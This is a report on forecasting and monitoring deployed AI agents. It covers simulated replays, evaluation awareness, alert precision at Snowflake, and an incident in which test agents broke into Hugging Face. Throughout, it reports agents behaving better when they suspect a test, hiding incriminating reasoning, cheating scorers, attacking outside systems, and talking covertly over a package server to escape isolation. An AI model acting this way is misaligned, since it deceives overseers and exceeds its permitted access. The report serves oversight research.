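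Forecasts from two-year-old conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The forecasts from the older conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest but useful to outside auditors, because the older conversations still contained some information about how often the new models would misbehave.

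The graders rely on a model's private reasoning to recognise deception, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Since it contains chats, it is little help in forecasting what an agent will do with a payment tool or a company's code.

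### Imitating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. If the new refund agent pays a customer in a replayed conversation, it must not move real money, but it needs a believable response from the payment service to continue. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, servers and websites that have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast.

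Williams and colleagues instead had a language model write the response each tool would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. They kept each trajectory up to the last request, and GPT-5.5 redid the work after that point with simulated tools.

The imitator, also GPT-5.4, had four resources. It could read the original run, so it could return the same result for an identical call and a plausible variation for a similar one. This also let it reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands that needed no outside connection. It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations. It could also read from network services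 but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another GPT-5.4-based model (the discriminator) the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This result depends on how good the discriminator is. OpenAI reports that in a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, the simulated ending won only 42% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol also produced the runs. Still, a stronger discriminator may detect differences that a weaker one misses.

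Even a perfect score would reveal little about harmful actions, because they are so rare. OpenAI grades misaligned actions from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses a similar scale and reports that the simulated GPT-5.5 took level 3 actions in 0.01% of cases. If the simulator prevented all of these actions, the discriminator's score would change by at most 0.01 percentage points.

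The imitator also has the least information when the new agent does something the old one didn't. Suppose the original agent asked for permission before deleting a database on a remote server, and the new one deletes it immediately. The imitator can't learn the effects of the deletion from the original run or through read-only access. The simulated run still records that the agent tried to delete the database, but anything the agent does afterwards, such as admitting the mistake or hiding it, is a reaction to a response that the imitator made up.

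Comparing rates of misbehaviour is more informative. When GPT-5.4 redid its own coding work with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality, and the differences were just about within the margin of error. OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and the company saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of the new model. This is the best evidence so far that such a simulation can predict serious misbehaviour by agents. It is weaker evidence than a forecast from old conversations alone would have been, because some of the openings used in the simulation came from employees already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warns that results from its staff don't directly measure the risk among outside customers.

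Graders may be a growing weakness of these simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's graders for earlier coding simulations relied on the model's reasoning, so if they still do, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour has become harder to see. GPT-6 Astra also respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol in other OpenAI tests.

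### Simulated customers at a bank

Developers without past conversations to draw on have to simulate the customers as well. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how Nubank did this for an agent that helps customers with card deliveries. Nubank used Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI, two of whose employees co-wrote the paper. A language model simulated each customer and generated the responses to the agent's tool calls.

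The researchers compared 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each of four agent versions that Nubank had released. A language model judged every conversation on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. The table gives the average failure rate. The last column is for a simpler simulator made of two language models with the same background information but no software to plan the conversations.

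| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but reversed the other two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation between real and simulated scores (0.74) high, but four versions are too few to establish much. A random ranking would agree with the real one at least as well one time in six. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last, so a developer who used it to decide whether to release an agent might have rejected the one that served real customers best.

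Snowglobe's simulated customers were not very realistic. They typically wrote 111 words and sent six messages per conversation, compared with 19 words and three messages for real customers. Seven experts who read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, without seeing the tool calls, classified 77 of the 100 correctly. A simulation can evidently help rank versions of an agent even if its customers write too much, but it would be much worse as a reference for an alarm. No simulated customer sent more than eight messages, while about one real conversation in 20 had ten or more, so an alarm for unusually long conversations based on the simulation would flag all of those.

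Nubank also used the simulator to develop a broader agent for managing cards. The best of five versions transferred customers to a human unnecessarily in 16.0% of simulated conversations, compared with 22.4% for the starting version. In a live trial, Nubank gave some customers the new agent and others the old card-delivery agent. The share of customers who finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. Its satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage of critics, was almost 37 points higher.

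These are large improvements, but the trial didn't test the simulator's prediction, because it compared the new agent with its predecessor, while the simulation compared versions of the new agent with each other. Nubank could have seen the same improvement if it had chosen the new agent's starting version. The live trials also didn't include candidates that failed in simulation, so they can't show how often the simulator rejects a good agent.

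Nubank later used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of the card-management agent, most of them with open-weight models, and chose one with Qwen3.5. In simulation, this model failed to look up the necessary information properly in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the existing model. The developers used that result to improve the Qwen model's instructions before the live trial. The share of customers who finished without a human then rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. The simulation was useful because it revealed a weakness that the developers could fix, even if the failure rate with real customers would have been different.

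During a simulation, the agent may read from some live sources, such as the bank's knowledge base, but it gets invented responses from any tool that stores or changes data. Alcobaça and colleagues state that developers therefore can't learn how the systems behind those tools behave, how quickly they respond, or what lasting effects the agent's actions have. Snowglobe keeps tool responses consistent within each conversation but has no database shared between conversations, so no simulated run would show an agent ordering a customer a second replacement card the next day because the first order hadn't been saved. The live trials measured satisfaction and requests for a human, and neither is a good way to detect harmful actions, because a customer who receives a refund she isn't owed will probably be satisfied and have no reason to ask for a human.

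### Finding a failure that was not on the list

Calculator hacking is the only new kind of misaligned behaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their automated audit found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is a success for searching simulated replies without a fixed list of behaviours, since no grader for calculator hacking existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. But the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit. It was also unusually easy to find, since OpenAI reports that no other misaligned behaviour in the study occurred as often as calculator hacking did with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence of what the audit can detect.

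For GPT-5.4, researchers predicted in advance that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This threshold assumes that the audit always recognises a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour with a rate of one in 35,000 would occur 20 times on average in such a sample, and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten new behaviours, the total chance of missing one is at most 5%. The audit found none, as predicted. But the calculation doesn't apply if the audit overlooks some kinds of behaviour however often they occur, and calculator hacking is the only new behaviour on which anyone has checked the audit.

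OpenAI has tested its monitor for coding agents under conditions closer to a novel failure. The monitor's instructions describe known categories of misbehaviour, so the researchers removed most or all of the description of one category and had the monitor grade real examples of it. The monitor still graded 95% of the level 3 examples at level 2 or higher, but it graded fewer than half of them at level 3. Reviewers at OpenAI mainly read runs graded level 3 or 4, so most serious misbehaviour of an undescribed kind would have been graded too low for the usual review. OpenAI is working on extra steps to pick out unusual cases at the lower levels, but these will give reviewers more harmless runs to read.

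Some failures never reach the monitor because the simulation doesn't produce them. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Simulating more conversations or using stratified sampling would help with rare failures.

Neither remedy works if the failure depends on something the older model couldn't do. Suppose the shop lets its new refund agent change the bank account on a customer's profile. In last month's conversations, fraudsters had no reason to spend ten messages persuading the agent to change an account, because it couldn't. Replaying all of those conversations wouldn't show how the new agent handles such an attempt. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results across similar GPT-5 models are not evidence about a sudden change in what a model can do. To test the new tool, the shop would have to write the fraudster's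 messages itself, and the test would again be limited to frauds its developers can imagine.

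## Whether agents recognise simulations and act differently in them

If the shop writes the fraudster's messages itself, the refund agent may notice that the fraudster is invented. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so or acts differently. If the agent obeys the shop's rules more carefully when it suspects a test, the baseline describes only how it behaves in tests.

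Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and 2% of the runs it takes to be tests. It recognises 60% of simulated runs as tests and mistakes 1% of real ones for tests. It then breaks the rule in 5.2% of simulated runs (0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%) and 9.9% of real ones. If a new version recognises 90% of simulated runs but is otherwise identical, the simulated rate drops to 2.8%. The developer sees an improvement, although the rate in real runs is still 9.9%.

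Let a be the share of runs the agent takes for tests, and b its rate of misbehaviour. If nothing else differs between simulation and real use,

simulated rate − real rate = (a in simulation − a in real use) × (b when it suspects a test − b when it doesn't).

In the example, this is (0.60 − 0.01) × (2% − 10%), or −4.7 percentage points. Recognition distorts the baseline only if the agent suspects a test more often in simulation than in real use and also acts on the suspicion. An unusually careful baseline makes an alarm more likely to catch real rule-breaking, but also more likely to go off over harmless differences, such as asking customers for fewer confirmations.

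### Asking, listening and comparing

The simplest measurement is to show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. It repeated the exercise with 12 mostly newer models and 746 transcripts, and found AUROCs from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the newest model tested was also the company's best at the task.

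How often a model identifies a test depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motivation behind a set of coding tests, it classified at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified over 89% as tests. They treat the result of direct questioning as an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has verified.

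Researchers also measure how often a model mentions a test without being asked about it. They use a language model to search the agent's private reasoning for such remarks. The grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026) count hedged remarks ("this might be a test") and comments about being in a simulated environment. The result is a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Some researchers therefore look at internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the activations of six models separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7, but this doesn't show that the models use that information.

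Researchers have to compare runs to find out whether recognising a simulation changes an agent's behaviour. They can tell a model that it is in a test, suppress the activations associated with that belief, or match test cases with similar real ones. OpenAI also uses a language model to judge, from an agent's reasoning, whether the agent acted on thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI calls this behaviour "oversight gaming" and acknowledges that the judgement doesn't establish cause and effect.

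### GPT-5.2 in tests, simulations and real use

Williams and colleagues applied the direct question and two measures of spontaneous reasoning to GPT-5.2. One measure counted explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. The other counted "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
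|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Mentioned an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoned about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are less alarming than they look, because GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. An agent also has little reason to do arithmetic differently just because it recognises an exam. The alignment tests are more worrying, because the model reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of those runs. Most of the real conversations it misclassified seemed to come from users who were informally testing it or wanted help with schoolwork.

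Deployment simulation, which replays real conversations up to a user's message, did much better. All three of its rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. It also predicted that GPT-5.4 would mention being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 2.2.

However, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations in the comparison with traditional tests, whereas before a release it would replay an older model's. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affects whether other models take it for a test. All six models in one experiment rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and differences between model families remained even after the researchers replaced the last nine messages. The older model's style might therefore make a replayed conversation look more or less like a test than the new model's own style would.

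### What developers report for current models

Spontaneous awareness can grow during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Li and colleagues cite an increase from 20% to 80% during the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that realistic openings don't always stop agents from suspecting a test. In simulated coding tasks based on OpenAI employees' work, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original runs was 0.76%, but several models produced those runs, so part of the difference may be due to GPT-6 Astra tending to suspect tests everywhere. OpenAI also found almost identical rates of metagaming in real use and simulation. But the thirteenfold difference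 in stated awareness between the simulated and original runs is much larger than any Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2.

Awareness was far more common in Apollo's six adversarial environments. GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against GPT-6 Astra's alignment.

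Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model didn't always express it in words. For Mythos 5.2, the company reported that the model's internal activations connected recognition of a test with a concrete choice in 43% of automated audits (a score of 6 or more out of 10), compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a developer can't correct a baseline without knowing the direction of the error.

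These percentages can't be used to rank the companies' models, because Apollo counted remarks in adversarial tests, while Anthropic scored internal signs in its own audits. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Better behaviour, worse behaviour or no change

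Several experiments confirm the common worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. The joint study by Apollo and OpenAI found causal evidence that awareness of an alignment test made models less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding relevant information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted shortcut, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, finding no effect in one model is not enough to assume that its successor will be unaffected.

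*AI models can answer differently when they are told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes a study in which researchers gave ten mostly older models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. The models obeyed the rule more often when told that somebody might monitor their answers, by about 5 percentage points for one model and 50 for another. Because the prompt mentioned monitoring, the study doesn't measure how often a model would notice a simulation by itself.

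Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal signals of evaluation awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, the model then cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but its deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with the signals suppressed, it misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Recognising a simulation may therefore distort some parts of a baseline much more than others.

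Other evidence suggests that recognising a test often makes no difference to behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But comparing runs in which a model says it is in a test with runs in which it doesn't can underestimate the effect of recognition, because the model may sometimes recognise the test without saying so.

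At OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

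Hsu and Arnesen think the models' guesses about the purpose of the test were decisive. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. The real cases only roughly matched the test, and harder cases may also have led to more wrong guesses. Still, a developer can't assume that the real agent will behave worse than the baseline.

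An agent might also behave worse in a simulation because it believes its actions there have no consequences. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in which all the tools were simulated. The agent attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are weaker evidence of danger in real use. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. An agent that makes this mistake can behave in real use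 as it does in a simulation.

### Realistic openings and tools

Starting from real conversations removes many artificial cues. If the refund agent took 5.4% of real runs and 14% of simulated ones for tests, the earlier formula would give an error of only 0.7 percentage points. That is the largest difference between real and simulated runs compatible with the results for GPT-5.2. But an average can hide the fact that the agent is most suspicious in the runs that matter. It might accept every request about a water bottle as real and suspect a test whenever somebody tempts it to break a rule. Starting from real conversations also doesn't help with tools that the older agent didn't have.

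Better tool imitation deals with cues that appear later in the run. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the opening is real, and that a newer model may recognise an environment that seemed realistic to an older one. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, compared GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs side by side with the original runs and mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about awareness than the difference in how often the models mentioned a test. However, an agent can't compare two versions as the judge did, and a more capable agent may notice discrepancies that the judge misses, so the developer needs to repeat the check for each new model.

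### Checking awareness before trusting the baseline

Li and colleagues recommend reporting the agent's awareness of being tested alongside every safety result. For a baseline, the developer can run the same awareness grader on simulated and real runs of the current agent, separately for normal, safety and adversarial conditions. If awareness is much higher in simulation, the developer should treat the baseline as a record of how the agent behaves when tested. An unreleased version has no real runs to compare, so the developer would have to wait for a limited trial or assume that the new version notices simulations no more than its predecessor does.

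According to a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had clearly recognised all three as tests in many runs. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them in runs where it didn't mention a test.

A less drastic option is to remove the runs in which the agent mentions a test. When OpenAI left out coding tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, GPT-6 Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement. This check can't rule out unstated awareness, and removing runs may also remove the tasks that most tempt the agent to misbehave. The sample is also small, with only 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra and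 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the full set.

Developers with access to a model's activations can also try to directly suppress its awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who had trained a model to act differently in tests. By adjusting its activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. They could check this result because they had created the difference themselves. A developer testing an ordinary agent doesn't already know how it will act with real users, and the adjustment might change more than the agent's belief about being in a test.

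### Why adversarial scenarios are the hardest case

None of these remedies works well for the adversarial condition. A customer who hides instructions in tiny print on a receipt is unusual in a simulation and in real life. If the developer makes the receipt look more ordinary, that may remove the attack the developer wanted to study.

The developer should compare simulated attacks with real attacks rather than ordinary conversations, because real obstacles can look like tests. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned a test in up to 24% of the real cases with warnings. However, the developer may have very few real attacks to use. Replaying recorded attacks would give the agent realistic openings, but the records include only attacks that somebody noticed, and an attacker who adapts to the new agent will send messages that aren't in them.

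## Deployed agents: monitoring records, surveys and incidents

Several companies now monitor deployed agents and have published some of what they found. None mentions using a reference baseline recorded in simulation, so their reports aren't direct evidence of how well one works. But the reports do show what happens after an alarm, which would be much the same whatever the alarm was based on.

### A statistical filter and a reader

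Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, so far offered only as a private preview, is a service for companies that run agents on Google's cloud. Google announced it at its Cloud Next conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. In the first, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions. In the second, a language model reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third examines individual tool calls.

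Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue, without causing an error or breaking an explicit rule. The system's first layer detects the number of calls and the repetition. The language model then classifies this as systematic copying of the catalogue and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%. However, an employee preparing for an audit might make the same requests, and the calls alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

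The language model analyses only the sessions that the first layer passes on. If the first layer picks out 70% of harmful sessions and the model detects 90% of those, the system catches 63%. Even a perfect model would raise this only to 70%. A refund to the wrong account involves the usual number of calls, so the first layer would probably not pass it to the model, which could have detected the error. The analysis also runs separately from the agent's work to avoid slowing it down. A developer can therefore use a finding to block later tool calls, but not the suspicious call itself, which the agent has already made.

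Google can't enrol an agent until the agent has produced logs, so the service offers no protection before the agent is running. Monitors that learn from real use also need time. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, an unofficial talk summary and therefore a weak source, describes a monitor that updates its baseline with every session and scores new sessions by how many standard deviations they are from that baseline. The monitor's operators expect about 14 days of noise from each new agent.

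Google is also working on a way for customers to write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Testing them on simulated runs with planted faults would also be useful, because past traffic may contain few recognised failures.

### What Snowflake's reviewers found

The most detailed public count of alerts comes from the data company Snowflake. Its detector looks for dangerous activity, mainly by people who use an agent to break into computer systems, and doesn't measure distance from a simulated baseline. Snowflake's *When software starts taking actions* reports what reviewers concluded about 610 flagged sessions from the company's own staff.

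| Reviewers' verdict | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

The detector's precision on these sessions was therefore between 3.4% and 8.0%, depending on how the 28 unresolved cases turn out. Snowflake doesn't present this as the accuracy to expect in regular use, since the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied conservative criteria. The count also doesn't measure how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

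Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, troubleshooting and checks of who had which permissions. The detector's confidence did not reliably show which alerts were real. A deviation score would probably have the same difficulty. If a security engineer's agent scans the company's network, its run will be far from a baseline of ordinary office work. The developer could record a separate baseline for security staff, but then a real attack by one of them would look normal. In both cases the reviewer needs to know whether anyone authorised the work, and the trajectory often lacks that information.

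In a second article, Snowflake describes trials of a two-stage detector. A small model screens every trajectory, and a larger one examines the suspicious ones with more context. The first trial covered about 6,000 sessions by staff who attack the company's systems to test them. The detector initially found potentially risky activity by every tester, but issued no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. This is a good result if none of their agents went beyond what the testers were allowed to do. But a detector that excused everything authorised staff did would have produced the same result, so the trial needed some sessions with known violations.

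The second trial covered about 12,000 trajectories from ordinary engineers. The detector flagged three people. One case was real, since an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, in which engineers were developing software in a way that resembled mapping a network. Three other models reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector hadn't flagged, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This is a sensible way to look for missed cases, but Snowflake doesn't report how many it found.

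Snowflake now runs the detector on about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most 36. If its precision were the 3.4% from the earlier review, about one of those 36 would be a real problem. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different samples. A large company can manage to review a few dozen alerts a day. The low precision is consistent with the base-rate calculation for rare misconduct.

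### How security teams rate their own baselines

Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural monitoring, surveyed 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. According to IT Brew, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. The margin of error would be about four percentage points if the sample were random, but neither IT Brew nor Help Net Security explains how Abnormal AI recruited the respondents. The company also benefits if potential customers believe their monitoring has a gap.

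Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports that nearly half of respondents rated their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. About half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 72% who said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour by non-human accounts, a category that includes agents, than by people. Perhaps many respondents were thinking of accounts that run nightly backups, for which normal behaviour is easy to define.

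The survey concerns baselines learned from past activity, not from simulation. It is still relevant because respondents named false alarms and the difficulty of defining normal behaviour as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines. One security chief described AI activity that lasted only 30 seconds on a virtual machine. His team might see the network traffic but not be able to tell which agent caused it, and so would not know which baseline to use.

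Patricia Titus, who works for Abnormal AI, blames poor record-keeping. Many companies don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them, because staff began using agents before anyone set up controls. A developer who simulates an agent before release at least knows that it exists and what its job is. But the developer's baseline won't help a customer who gives the agent different tools without telling anyone.

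Just over half of the respondents said their organisations usually needed at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind, which is long enough for an agent to take many actions.

### Signs of an agent outside human control

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine whether outsiders could use mainly public information to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts in AI security, intelligence, cybersecurity and related fields.

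The experts considered an agent's output the most reliable sign. They would look for agents that do far more than their task requires, or that use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. A simulated baseline could help identify excess work, because it shows how many steps and files a task normally takes. Timing was less useful because, although an agent may work for days without a break, people can imitate that pattern with ordinary software.

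Bollinger and colleagues treat anomaly detection as the practical way to combine such signs, but concede that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents. When they published it in June 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of an AI system outside human control. They were more concerned about agents that companies had deployed legitimately. Developers mostly test models in controlled conditions, whereas a deployed agent works with old software it has never encountered and staff who may not understand it. Staff also tend to check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, which affects how quickly they notice a failure. A monitor that watches only the agent wouldn't detect this change.

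### The breach at Hugging Face

A few weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents worked in isolated environments, but they could install software packages from a shared internal server. Most of the agents involved in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some used GPT-5.6 Sol.

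The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among these 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server to exchange messages and reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find information about the test.

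OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Most seemed to want to learn how the automated scorer worked because they believed it would check whether they had solved their tasks honestly, which OpenAI's version did not do.

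The table is based on OpenAI's technical report, except for the date on which Hugging Face cut off the agents, which is from METR.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message on the package server during training | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
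| 26–27 June | Took control of the server and probed the network | An alert led staff to the test and the message board, but they advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server | After another alert, staff found the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet and set up a new board after the tests resumed | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access on 13 July |
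| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's internal systems | A third alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach |

OpenAI had simulated individual agents attacking test software. It had also trained agents to work together using an official tool, but not to collaborate on unrelated tasks through a server meant for software downloads.

Several recorded features of the runs would probably have looked unusual against a baseline, but this is an inference because nobody made the comparison at the time. Agents wrote to a server that they only needed to download from. They also contacted outside websites in runs that were supposed to have no internet access, which a simple rule could have detected without a baseline.

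The choice of reference would have mattered a great deal. OpenAI trained the main research model while the first message board was active, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs. A baseline recorded from training in June could therefore have included use of the message board as normal behaviour. Comparing each agent with others running at the same time could also have failed, because joining the attack was normal among agents already active on the board. METR found that more than 90% of those 533 agents took part.

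Even a comparison with the whole test might not have worked. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board, and an alert threshold set at the 99th percentile of the same runs would have flagged at most a sixth of them. Setting the threshold on a clean set of earlier runs, rather than on runs that nobody has inspected, would avoid this problem.

### Alerts that didn't stop the agents

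OpenAI's monitoring raised two alerts before the breach. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises, the problem was partly that the company didn't act on what it saw. The staff who investigated the June alert correctly traced it to ExploitGym and the message board. OpenAI doesn't explain why they let the test continue, but a likely reason is that signs of hacking seem normal in a test of hacking, so tracing the alert to the test made it look harmless even though it was correct.

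In July, staff repaired the server and reported the weakness to the company that makes the software. Colleagues had noticed in May and June that the agents were communicating, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realise this or why it mattered. They dealt with the compromised server and resumed the tests two days later. A baseline that counted messages between agents might have drawn attention to the behaviour instead of the damage, though someone would still have had to decide to count them.

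Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted anomaly detection first revealed the attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model sorts important signals from routine activity in the company's security logs, and the combination of several signals revealed the breach. The company then used agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

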